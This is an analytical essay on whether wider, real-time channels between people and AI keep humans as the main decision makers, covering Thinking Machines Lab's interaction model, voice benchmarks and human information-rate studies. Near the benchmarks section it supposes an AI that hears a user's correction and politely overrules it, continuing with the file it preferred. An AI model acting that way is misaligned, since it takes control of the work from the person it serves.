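# Human-AI interaction bandwidth and whether real-time tools can keep people the main decision makers

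## What is the argument for a wider channel between people and AI?

Human-AI interaction is the exchange of information between a person and an AI system while they produce something together, such as a program, a report or a treatment plan. One form is delegation, in which a person gives the AI a task and comes back for the result. For example, she might type a request to an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) and return an hour later. If the agent misread her request in the first minute, she won't find out until she returns. Another form is live collaboration, in which the person can see, correct and redirect the AI while it is working. Someone who sees the system take a wrong turn can correct it before any later work depends on the mistake.

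Channels between people and AI differ in their bandwidth, their latency and whether both sides can be active at once. Interaction bandwidth is the amount of usable information that passes between person and AI per unit of time, in either direction. Latency is the delay between one side's signal and the other side's response. A channel can be good on one measure and poor on the other. A ten-page brief carries a lot of information but may not be answered until the next morning, while a stop button works at once but carries only one instruction. In a turn-based exchange, such as letters, neither side takes anything in until the other has finished. In a full-duplex exchange, such as a phone call, both sides can send and receive at the same time.

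Some of those who fear that people will lose their place in decisions as AI improves put part of the blame on this channel. Thinking Machines Lab, the company that Mira Murati founded after she left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2024, made the case in two posts of May and July 2026 and built a model on it. The company does not number its steps, but the argument comes to four premises:

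1. Good results need human knowledge and judgment that the model lacks.
2. Present interfaces carry too little of that knowledge and judgment.
3. A wider two-way channel lets more through and makes the AI's work easier to understand, so joint performance (the quality of what a person and an AI produce together) rises.
4. People whose judgment continuously shapes the work remain in charge.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the quality of the work, while premise 4 is about who controls it. The hope that better tools can keep people in charge depends entirely on premise 4.

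### The case as Thinking Machines makes it

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, the 11 May 2026 post that announced the model, holds that in most real work users cannot "fully specify their requirements upfront and walk away", and that they get good results by clarifying as they go. The company's July mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, adds that much of what a chef or a shopkeeper knows is tacit, meaning that they use it in their work but cannot fully put it into words.

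The July post also acknowledges that premise 1 does not apply to chess and mathematics, where AI can advance quickly without a human partner because the goal is fixed and easy to express and the machine has all the relevant information. So the premise holds for some tasks and fails for others, often within one job. For example, fixing a software bug that comes with a failing test looks much like chess, while choosing which of forty bugs matters most to customers looks more like running the shop.

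A drawback of a wider channel is that the AI's owner may be able to record whatever a person puts through it, and a model trained on those recordings has more of that person's knowledge. The July post recognises this danger, at least in other companies' products, and objects to AI that extracts a snapshot of an organisation's knowledge and then replaces it with a standard offering.

The complaint about interfaces is mainly about what models can perceive. Thinking Machines argues in its post that a general-purpose commercial model can't perceive what the user is doing until the user finishes typing or speaking, and that it takes in nothing new while generating its answer unless the user interrupts. Thinking Machines allows for exceptions among smaller and specialised models. At a Bloomberg conference in June, Murati described today's models as almost "deaf and blind" while they think, and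 said that people tell each other a lot through silences and interruptions (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*, 2026).

The July post sums this up as "a small text box and a long wait", which are two different problems. The text box limits bandwidth. When someone has delegated an hour's work, the wait is mostly the time the agent needs to do it, and no interface shortens that. A live channel could make the wait useful by letting the person check on the work and steer it.

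The May post concludes from the narrow channel that people increasingly drop out of work that still needs them "because the interface has no room for them". The evidence it cites for this is ambiguous. It quotes a model card (a developer's published description of a model) in which a rival laboratory reported that the model's benefits were less clear when people used it interactively, that some of them found it too slow, and that long autonomous runs brought out its coding ability better. Thinking Machines treats the passage as a sign that developers do not build for people who stay in the loop, but it is just as much a report that delegating worked better with that model. People who delegate for that reason are making a sensible choice that has little to do with the text interface.

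The company bases premise 3 on how people work with each other. The May post cites Clark and Brennan, who wrote in 1991 that it helps communication when people can interact with the same things, receive information as the other person produces it, and send and receive at once. Email offers little of this, and the company asks readers to compare settling a crucial disagreement by email with settling it in person. A wider channel should help in both directions, since a narrow one also limits how much of the model's work a person can understand. The company's solution is what it calls an interaction model, which is trained to perceive and respond continuously, without separate software to detect turns.

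The claim that joint performance rises does not specify a baseline. Augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, whether or not they do better than the AI alone. Synergy is a much harder standard, because the pair must do better than whichever of the two performs best alone. A pair might do better over a wide channel than over a narrow one and still do worse than the AI by itself, and then an employer who cares only about results has no reason to keep the person. Thinking Machines fairly complains that the field's usual measure does not capture joint performance, since the research organisation METR charts the length of the software tasks that models can complete autonomously. But Thinking Machines gives no figure for joint performance in the July post either, and says that a laboratory cannot measure it on its own.

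Premise 4 appears in the July post, which gives the company's mission as building AI "that extends human will and judgment" and lists among its technical directions interfaces through which personal judgment can continuously influence the AI's work. Murati was more direct in June, when, according to CEOInterviews, she called "high bandwidth interaction" critical to people's agency and to their place in the loop. But she says in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on human-AI collaboration* that a human "in the loop" sounds like a checkpoint where somebody signs off. She prefers the image of a tandem bike, on which both riders pedal, the stronger one pedals harder uphill, and both keep their hands on the steering.

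In CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety*, Murati says the more durable path is to keep humans in the loop "for as long as we can". She promises less here than the mission statement suggests, and she treats the human role as something that may end.

Thinking Machines sells the kind of product the argument recommends. Covering the May launch, Semafor noted that the company had $2 billion in venture funding and needed to offer something different enough to draw users away from OpenAI and Anthropic. Observer reported in June that Murati planned to release the interaction model publicly later in the year. On 15 July, within days of the second post, the company released its first AI model for broad use, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. The company openly explains its commercial interest in its July post: it profits when customers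 tailor AI to their own strengths, whereas a laboratory with a single model for everyone profits by absorbing those strengths. This interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people with no commercial stake, though it doesn't make the argument's premises false.

### Older versions of the idea

The argument is more than sixty years old. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a general trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day. The general would formulate his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then deliver twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, long after the battle had ended. Licklider, a psychologist, wanted "much tighter coupling" between people and computers, so that a person could think with a computer as with a colleague.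 He considered input and output equipment the least advanced part of computing because most machines offered almost nothing better than an electric typewriter.

Licklider anticipated premise 1 and its exception. He wrote that a user who can think a problem through in advance has no need of symbiosis; the case for it lies in problems that people can only formulate by working on them. In 1957 he tried to log his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. Licklider wanted people to hand clerical work to machines and also to talk to them continuously, but the log supports only the first.

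He thought a military commander might have only ten minutes for a critical decision. But he guessed that a corporation president would take up symbiosis with a computer only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. On that view, low latency adds little unless events move too fast for ordinary deliberation.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart described the bottleneck from the human side in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. A person's entire effect on the world, he wrote, comes from what he can transmit through "limited motor channels", based on what he receives through limited senses. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and his tools, language and methods, not only the channel, and he expected a change in one part to spread through the rest. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies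 any line of text it passes over. A writer who can rearrange old drafts in moments can write down thoughts in any order and sort them later, and so can manage more complicated ideas. If Engelbart was right, a faster channel helps only after people have changed their habits to use it, and a trial on the first day would understate its value.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, adds the worry about losing control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated a fear from an essay he had published about a year earlier, that superintelligent AI built in the wrong way could bring "irreversible human disempowerment". According to ForkLog's summary, the earlier essay tied human well-being to cooperation between people and computers, and suggested brain-computer interfaces as a possible first step. In February 2026 Buterin replied to a developer who had described building an autonomous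 agent. He wrote that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing", as reported in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. His immediate complaint was about quality. He said agents that run far from human feedback produce slop instead of solving useful problems. This is premise 3 in reverse, and his short post gave no evidence for it.

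A related academic paper, *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026), goes further than any of them. It claims that intelligence and creativity arise in the interaction itself, beyond what either participant brings, and that judging AI by its finished outputs hides how a collaboration unfolded. That would give researchers a reason to study live exchanges closely, but it does not settle who directs them.

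### Contributing and deciding

The main decision maker in a piece of work is the party that sets the goals, understands the choices that matter, and can change the outcome in time. Someone can easily meet one of these conditions and not another. Suppose a hospital manager uses an AI system to plan staffing. She sets the goals if she, rather than the system's vendor, decides how to weigh shorter waiting times against overtime. To understand the choices that matter, she doesn't need to follow every swapped shift, but she does need to know that the plan closes a ward at weekends and what the alternative would cost. She must also learn of the closure early enough to reverse it, so even a full and clear explanation on Monday morning would come too late.

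In another version of that hospital, every nurse has a headset with a live, full-duplex link to the system. All day they tell it who is exhausted, which patient needs watching and which form is inaccurate. The system answers at once and explains each change. The rota improves, perhaps beyond what the manager or the system could have produced alone. Premises 1 to 3 are true here, and the nurses' judgment continuously shapes the work. Yet the nurses are not in charge of it. The system weighs what they say against a target they did not set and may never have seen, and when it overrules them, its plan goes ahead.

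So premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. Bandwidth measures how much of a person's knowledge gets into the work, while control depends on whose view prevails when the parties disagree. Licklider had already seen people contribute without being in control in the large computer-centred information and control systems of his day, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines". Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so operators filled the gaps, present "more to help than to be helped". He did not count such systems as symbiosis. In his own version, people would set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years", but he stipulated that division of labour rather than deriving it from the tight coupling.

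Murati's tandem analogy has the same gap. On an ordinary tandem, only the front rider steers, even if the rear rider supplies most of the power and feels every turn through the frame. Her version lets both riders steer. Premise 4 requires this shared control, but a wider channel does not provide it by itself. A two-way channel also lets the machine influence the person, so some of the judgment the person contributes may have started as the machine's suggestion.

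The inference also fails in the other direction, because a person can stay in charge through a very narrow channel. Licklider's corporation president can stop a project by reading a briefing, asking a few questions and saying no. He contributes almost no information to the work, but he may still pass all three tests if the briefing includes the choices that matter and reaches him in time. A wider channel could help by showing him a choice that the briefing left out, or by showing it sooner, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than that claimed in premise 4.

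Some source of authority would close the gap. Engelbart distinguished the separate skills that go into a memo from the "executive capability" that calls on them in the right order, and a main decision maker has to keep that capability. Davis reports computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that designers can combine high human control with high automation, which treats control as a design goal in its own right. Thinking Machines doesn't rely on the channel alone either. In its July post, the company says organisations should own their models and train the weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour), because instructions typed into a prompt change only the surface. In her June interview, Murati asked for checks and balances in AI governance so that decisions do not depend on one person. An organisation could adopt all of these measures without a channel wider than a text box.

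## How does a real-time interaction model work?

Most voice assistants still work in turns, so they don't provide the live channel that Thinking Machines wants. A small program called a voice-activity detector monitors the microphone and estimates from the sound when the speaker has finished. The much larger language model then receives what the person said and generates an answer. While generating it, the model takes in nothing new unless the user interrupts.

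A detector that marks the end of a turn too soon cuts the user off, and one that marks it too late makes the reply feel sluggish, according to OpenAI's account in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani). OpenAI's older voice mode relied on silence, so it could mistake a short pause or some background noise for the end of a turn, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Users who stopped to think in the middle of a sentence could therefore be interrupted.

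Thinking Machines objects that the detector is far less intelligent than the model it controls. The detector responds to sound regardless of meaning, which makes some useful requests impossible. A programmer can't ask such an assistant to speak up when she writes a bug, because there is no sound to signal the bug and so the detector doesn't trigger a response.

### Inside TML-Interaction-Small

TML-Interaction-Small, the company's interaction model, has no such detector. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each piece of input. It uses 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters, or about 4 per cent, so each step takes much less computation than running the whole model.

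Language models work on a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, sound or image. In an ordinary chat, the sequence holds the user's whole message, then the model's whole answer, then the next message. TML-Interaction-Small instead divides time into slices of 200 milliseconds, which the company calls micro-turns. It processes one slice of incoming sound, video or text, generates one slice of speech or text, and moves on to the next slice of input. The model still alternates between input and output in a single sequence, but it does so five times a second, which is fast enough that it seems to receive and respond at the same time.

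That sequence also includes silence and overlapping speech. The model can therefore use the length of a pause and what came before it to estimate whether the speaker is thinking or has finished. It can also track elapsed time from the same record, so a user can ask how long she took to write a function.

This design requires the system to have a new slice of speech ready five times a second. If a slice isn't ready when the previous one finishes playing, the voice stutters. Much of the engineering is meant to prevent this.

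Many systems use large separate networks, called encoders, to convert sound and images into a form the language model can use. Thinking Machines replaced these with much lighter components. Sound goes in as a coarse record of its energy in each frequency band, which a small embedding layer converts into the model's internal format. Images go in as 40-by-40 patches through another small network. A component called a flow head produces the outgoing sound. The company trained all of these components from scratch together with the main model.

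The server also needed changes. Existing software for running language models adds significant overhead to each request, which hardly matters when a user sends one message a minute but adds up when her device sends five a second. Thinking Machines reduces this overhead with what it calls a streaming session. The device still sends each slice as a separate request, but the server adds it to a sequence that stays in the graphics processor's memory, so it doesn't have to set up memory again each time. The company contributed a version of the feature to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

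A real-time interaction model has to respond within a fraction of a second, so it can't spend a minute reasoning. When a request needs longer thought, a web search or some other tool, the interaction model passes the request and the full conversation to a second model that runs in the background. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking and taking in new input. The background model sends back results as it produces them, and the interaction model works them into the conversation when they suit what the user is doing.

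The user talks live to one model while another carries out delegated work. This is live collaboration only if the user can see and redirect the background work before it is finished. The two models share their context, so a correction could reach both, but the company reports no test of how quickly a correction changes a running background task. Eight days after the launch, the company offered grants of $100,000 for research on interactivity. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) lists, among its suggested topics, how people can get live updates from agents during long tasks and steer them. The company evidently considers this problem unsolved, and people who can't steer lose the most influence during long tasks.

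### A correction in mid-sentence

Suppose a user asks about a contract and the AI starts to summarise the wrong one aloud. With ten seconds of the summary left, she says "no, the other file", which takes 1.2 seconds. The table compares three designs using illustrative timings. It assumes that the detector needs 0.2 seconds of sound to detect a voice and 0.5 seconds of silence to register that she has finished.

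| Time since she began speaking | Assistant that ignores interruptions | Assistant with a voice-activity detector | Interaction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | The model takes in nothing and the summary continues | The detector registers a voice and stops the playback, but the model has no words yet | The first slice of "no" enters the model's sequence |
| 0.4 s | No change | The system records her speech | The model has the word "no" and can fall silent |
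| 1.2 s | No change | She finishes, and the detector starts timing the silence | The model has the whole correction and can start switching files |
| 1.7 s | No change | The detector ends her turn, and the model receives her words for the first time | The model may already be answering |
| 10 s | The summary ends and she has to repeat herself | The answer about the other file is under way | The answer about the other file is under way |

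The detector may well silence the assistant sooner than the interaction model would. But it would also silence it for a cough, an "mm-hm" or a colleague talking nearby, because it reacts to sound alone. An interaction model could keep talking through those sounds and stop for the "no". It also gets the rest of the correction about half a second earlier, a modest gain in a single exchange. The gain is much larger over the assistant that ignores interruptions, but the better commercial products don't work that way.

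Products don't always reach the speeds in the table. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed how long ten voice systems took to fall silent after an interruption. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.61 seconds and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 1.74, so the user would have finished her correction before either stopped. Being able to listen while speaking doesn't make a system quick to react. Moshi, an open full-duplex model from 2024, took 0.96 seconds, but two newer open models, FLM-Audio and Raon-SpeechChat, took 4.13 and 5.20.

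A separate module can also use the meaning of what someone says. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes one that works on 240-millisecond chunks and can signal an interruption before the user finishes her sentence. On recorded interruptions, this early signal raised the share of successful responses from 89 to 98 per cent and cut the average time to a decision from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. The whole system, which chains separate components, scored 0.933 out of 1 on a combination of two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of live voice systems. Its average response time was 0.625 seconds. Like Thinking Machines' figures, these come from the developers themselves, and the two systems' combined scores aren't directly comparable.

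They still count against the company's strongest claim for its design. Thinking Machines argues that interactivity must be part of the model to improve as models grow, and it cites "the bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods tend to overtake hand-built ones. That is a prediction about how the two approaches will eventually compare, and at present a well-made module can compete.

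Zhang, in *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model*, similarly concludes that a model with the right software around it can give users essentially the same experience as the company's interaction model. Zhang tried to reproduce the company's demonstrations with a home-built system that used GPT Realtime for conversation and the coding agent Claude Code for tools. The system did well at fetching Uber's latest earnings and drawing a chart while talking. When asked to count animals as Zhang told a story, it counted the deer on time but miscounted the sheep, the coyote and the capybara. In a timed trivia game, the background model detected that time was up, but the system kept playing audio it had already generated. One person's comparison with videos the company selected isn't enough to establish Zhang's conclusion, and the failures were in timing, which the built-in design is supposed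 to fix.

### The company's own results

Thinking Machines compared its model mainly with versions of GPT-realtime and Gemini Live. Some have settings for how much they reason before answering, from "minimal" to "xhigh" (extra high). Only the most relevant rows and competing models appear here.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal) | GPT-realtime-2.0 (xhigh) | Gemini-3.1-flash-live (minimal) |
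|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1, turn-taking latency (lower is better) | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| FD-bench v1.5, average score | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| FD-bench v3, tasks passed at first attempt | 68.0%* | 52.0% | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| QIVD, questions about video | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| IFEval, following written instructions | 89.7% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 85.8% |

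*With the background model switched on.

"FD-bench" is the company's short name for Full-Duplex-Bench, which is different from another test called FD-Bench. According to *TASTE2* (2026), the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench covers four behaviours: waiting while the user pauses, giving brief feedback such as "mm-hm", taking the turn when the user finishes, and responding to an interruption. Turn-taking latency is the time from the end of the user's turn to the start of the reply. TML-Interaction-Small had a latency of 0.40 seconds, about a third of GPT-realtime-2.0's on its minimal setting, though Gemini's was much closer to TML-Interaction-Small's.

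The first version also counts how often a system wrongly starts talking during a pause, but Thinking Machines reports only the latency. A system can achieve a very low latency by responding too soon, so the model's pause score would have helped readers judge the 0.40 seconds.

Version 1.5 tests whether the system responds at the right times to prerecorded audio in which the user interrupts, says something like "mm-hm", talks to someone else, or has other voices in the background. TML-Interaction-Small leads by more than 20 points. But the test is small. Dong and colleagues count 499 items, none of them from real conversations. Version 3 adds tools, and the model also leads on tasks passed at the first attempt.

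Rivals beat TML-Interaction-Small on several measures of reasoning and perception. On Audio MultiChallenge, which measures intelligence and instruction-following in speech, GPT-realtime-2.0 scores about five points higher at its highest reasoning setting, but with four times the latency. TML-Interaction-Small also does poorly on QIVD, even though vision is one of its selling points. In this test, someone performs an action on video and asks a question aloud. Five of the six rival configurations score higher, led by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni at 59.0 per cent.

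Much of the system's intelligence comes from the background model. On BigBench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, the interaction model scores 75.7 per cent by itself, behind the older GPT-realtime-1.5 at 81.4. With the background model, it scores 96.5, almost level with the best rival. But the 0.40-second latency was measured on the interaction model alone, so users may not get the fastest reply and the best answer together.

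The company also wrote two tests. TimeSpeak checks whether a model can start speaking at times the user has chosen, for example by reminding her to breathe in and out every four seconds. CueSpeak checks whether it says the right thing at the right moment while she is still talking, for example by supplying a word in her original language each time she slips into another. Another language model grades the responses, which count only if both their meaning and their timing are right. According to *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a technical commentary on the design, the company's model scored 64.7 per cent on TimeSpeak, against 4.3 for GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal), and 81.7 per cent on CueSpeak, against 2.9.

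The rival's scores are so low largely because of how the tests work. The company designed CueSpeak so that a model has to talk over the user to get full marks, which a system that waits for its turn can't do. The results show that the new model has an ability the older design lacks, but they don't measure how useful that ability is. Even on TimeSpeak, which the company also made, TML-Interaction-Small missed more than a third of the items.

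Three more tests cover vision. The model has to count repeated movements such as push-ups, answer a question when the answer appears on screen, and say "start" and "stop" as an action begins and ends. The company says no existing model can meaningfully do any of these tasks, and that other models stay silent or answer wrongly.

Thinking Machines lists several limits. Continuous sound and video build up quickly (an hour contains 18,000 slices), so very long sessions still need careful management of what the model keeps in its context. The experience gets much worse on a poor connection. The company's larger models are too slow to run this way, so for now the live conversation itself has to use a smaller one, although the company planned to release bigger ones later in the year. It does not claim to offer a whole day of live collaboration.

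### Other full-duplex systems

Full-duplex AI existed before Thinking Machines' model. Moshi, from the laboratory Kyutai, could listen and speak at once in 2024. Nvidia released a similar open-source model, PersonaPlex, early in 2026, and Thinking Machines names Seeduplex as another full-duplex audio model. The company acknowledges that Moshi and PersonaPlex work without software to detect turns, but describes them as smaller models built for low latency rather than intelligence. It says its own model is new because it combines good interaction with stronger reasoning and adds vision.

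Moshi's results in DuplexAct show why the combination matters. Moshi interrupted in 67.5 per cent of the situations that called for it, far more often than any commercial system tested. But when Dong and colleagues used another language model to check what Moshi said next, none of those interruptions did what the situation required.

Other developers arrived at similar designs within weeks of the May announcement. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) reports that its developers had independently concluded that interactivity should come from the model itself. They kept the model to about 8 billion parameters so that more people could run and adapt it. They built in vision but left speech to replaceable modules, because they see voice as just one way to get information in and out. *DuplexOmni* (2026) separates live interaction from background thinking, much as Thinking Machines does.

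Semafor wrote at the May launch that the top laboratories could release something similar. OpenAI did so on 8 July with GPT-Live, a full-duplex system that replaced the turn detector in ChatGPT's voice mode. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, GPT-Live decides several times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and at launch it passed harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background. OpenAI offered free users a smaller version. The programmer Simon Willison, who had used a preview for a few weeks, called the new model "very impressive" on launch day in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Outside developers gained access in September, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

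OpenAI says people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the previous voice mode in 75.7 per cent of comparisons. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 0.7 to 75.2 per cent. The Decoder credits that jump to the background model, so it reflects better delegation more than higher bandwidth between user and model. GPT-Live also launched without video or screen sharing, so the user with two contracts could interrupt it easily but couldn't show it which file she meant.

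Thinking Machines has been slower to release its own system. In May it promised a limited preview within months, which SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model* (2026) reported would be open only to selected partners. Murati planned a public release for later in the year, but it doesn't appear to have happened by early November. The company's newest model at that point, Inkling 2 Small, doesn't support audio, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

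No independent test of TML-Interaction-Small seems to exist, perhaps because access is limited. DuplexAct, the broadest outside comparison of live voice systems so far, includes neither TML-Interaction-Small nor GPT-Live. The company's own comparison predates GPT-Live. TML-Interaction-Small may have led its rivals in May 2026, but it is unclear whether it still does.

### What the benchmarks leave out

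DuplexAct at least tests more than timing. Dong and colleagues assembled 4,691 test items, more than half of them from real conversations, and tested 14 systems, ten in live exchanges with a simulated user. They checked whether each system did the right thing at the right moment, and then whether what followed made sense.

The four commercial systems always stopped when the user interrupted, and in 79 to 90 per cent of cases they adapted to what she had said when they resumed. A correction like "no, the other file" would therefore probably work with any of them, if a little slowly. When the user instead asked for a shorter or simpler answer without wanting the system to stop, the ten systems usually kept talking, as they should, but on average only about 5 per cent of those responses became shorter or simpler.

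These systems seem to handle an interruption by treating it as a new question, roughly as turn-based systems do. Full duplex is supposed to let users steer a response that is still in progress, but these systems almost always fail at this. Their channel is open in both directions, but interaction bandwidth counts only usable information, so their bandwidth is much lower than it appears. TML-Interaction-Small might do better, based on its developer's scores, but someone outside the company needs to check them.

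Most tests also cover only part of what a live channel could carry. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) estimates that a full-duplex system might face a few dozen types of interaction, whereas FD-bench v1.5 covers four scenarios. Speech tests ignore gesture, gaze and facial expression. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* is meant to fill this gap with samples from natural two-person video calls. The gap matters for Thinking Machines' argument because a person may convey some of her tacit knowledge by how she points, hesitates or frowns.

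Better coverage would still leave out joint performance. In FD-bench v1.5 the user is a recording, so there is no work for the AI to improve or worsen. To measure joint performance, researchers would have to give real people real tasks, vary the channel, and grade the results against what the person and the AI each produce alone. A system could handle turn-taking perfectly and still make the user's work worse. For instance, someone working on a contract might end up with a worse one because the AI answers so smoothly that she never stops to read the clause herself.

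These tests also don't measure who decides. They record whether the AI stopped talking when the user objected and, at most, whether its next words fitted the objection. Suppose a user says "no, the other file" and the AI replies at once, politely and on topic, that the first file is the better choice, then carries on with it. The AI has been responsive even though it overruled her.

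## How much can a person tell an AI, or take in from it, each second?

Premise 2 is that current interfaces carry too little of what people know. This can only be true if people could send more than the interfaces let through, so it matters how fast people can express themselves. Researchers measure this speed in bits per second.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a manager can hold a meeting on Monday or Tuesday, and her colleague has no idea which she prefers. Her answer gives him one bit. If she were choosing among four equally likely days, it would give him two bits, and each further doubling of the options would add one more. The number of bits in a message also depends on what the receiver already knows, so an answer he expected would give him less information, and one he was already sure of would give him none.

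### Measured rates

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that deliberate human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information for someone who has read the preceding text, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they type random characters.

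The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. Striking a key a little harder doesn't change the text, so it counts as noise.

Zheng and Meister find similar rates in feats that need little movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The table shows more of their estimates.

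| Activity | Bits per second | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 | Digits recalled after five minutes of study |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 | The choice among the lights |
| Expert typing | 10 | Characters, at one bit each |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | The cube's arrangement |
| Listening to a talk at a comfortable pace | about 13 | 160 words a minute, at one bit per character |
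| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 17.7 | The order of the 52 cards |
| Reading | 28–45 | Characters, at one bit each |

These figures are rough, and Zheng and Meister think many of them could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Even with that margin, reading is well above 10 bits per second, so their overall figure of 10 is best taken as an order of magnitude.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated a higher rate for speech, about 39 bits per second. They recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages, measured each person's syllables per second, and multiplied that by the average information in a syllable, which they calculated from large collections of writing. The average ranged from about 5 bits in Basque to 8 in Vietnamese. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite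 divergent speech rates* (2019) explains, 5 bits is like guessing which of 32 syllables comes next, and 8 bits is like guessing among 256. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tended to talk faster, so the languages differed less in bits per second than in syllables per second.

The figure of 39 bits per second overstates how much a person tells a listener. Coupé and colleagues calculated how predictable each syllable is from the one before it in the same word. A listener who is following the whole sentence can predict much more, so each syllable tells her less. Zheng and Meister also say that the true rate is lower for this reason. In addition, Coupé's speakers had practised texts written by somebody else, and the researchers cut out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. The figure therefore measures how fast people can pronounce prepared sentences, and people often need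 much longer to decide what to say.

Most people also type far more slowly than an expert. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues tested 168,000 volunteers online for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, and their average speed was 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). At one bit per character, that is about 4 bits per second. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute produces about 13, so an average typist who switches to speech could send roughly three times as much. This supports premise 2 insofar as it criticizes the text box. But the gain doesn't depend on full duplex, because an ordinary turn-based voice assistant offers it too.

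A person making deliberate choices at 10 bits per second conveys 2 bits in each of TML-Interaction-Small's 200-millisecond slices, enough to pick one of four options. Shorter slices might let the model react sooner, but they wouldn't let a person make more decisions per second.

### Reading what an AI writes

The mismatch is larger in the other direction, from AI to person. Zheng and Meister say that a speed reader can triple the normal rate to about 700 words a minute, with some loss of comprehension. That implies a normal rate of about 4 words a second. If a model writes 75 words a second, a person reading at the normal rate would need nearly 19 hours to read an hour of its output. An hour of output from ten such models would take about 190 hours to read.

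The size of the gap depends on the assumed reading speed, but no plausible speed closes it. Zheng and Meister also estimate reading speed from eye movements, at roughly 6 to 9 words a second. At that speed, a single model would write between 8 and 13 times what a person can read. Difficult material, such as a contract or a computer program, would slow the reader down again.

An AI that speaks at 160 words a minute delivers fewer than 3 words a second, about a third less than a person could read in the same time. A live system would do better to let the person speak while it shows its work on a screen.

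Since she can't take in everything, someone or something has to choose what she sees. Zheng and Meister report that patients with electrode arrays implanted in their eyes remained legally blind after decades of effort. They suggest that, for people who have lost their sight, a computer should instead pick out the important objects and people in the scene and describe them aloud. An AI can likewise summarise its own work. In one minute, the model in the example writes 4,500 words and the person reads 240. Whether she understands the choices that matter depends much more on which 240 words she gets than on how fast the interface is.

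### Is the interface the bottleneck?

Zheng and Meister argue that human thought limits how fast people can send information. If they are right, a faster interface will add little. Speedcubers spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it, whereas solving would take much longer if slow hands were the main obstacle. The limit also applies when people think without moving. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although considering several lines of play at once would give them a great advantage.

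Language may reflect the same limit. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, found that earlier parts of a message share less information with later parts in real languages than in artificial baselines. They attribute this to a limit on how people process sequences. This fits Zheng and Meister's account, though it doesn't give a limit in bits per second.

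Communicating a decision may take much less time than making it, as a hospital rota shows. Suppose a manager has to assign 30 nurses to an early, late or night shift, or a day off, on each of 28 days. That makes 840 entries with four options each, or at most 1,680 bits. If she had already decided on every entry, she could type the whole rota in 14 minutes at one keystroke a second. The job takes her much longer because she has to work out who should work when. An AI could help mainly by checking rules and comparing alternatives, since a faster way to enter the rota would save her at most 14 minutes.

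Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements came from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would make the total vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and conscious judgment is what Thinking Machines most wants the channel to carry.

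### What a live channel could still add

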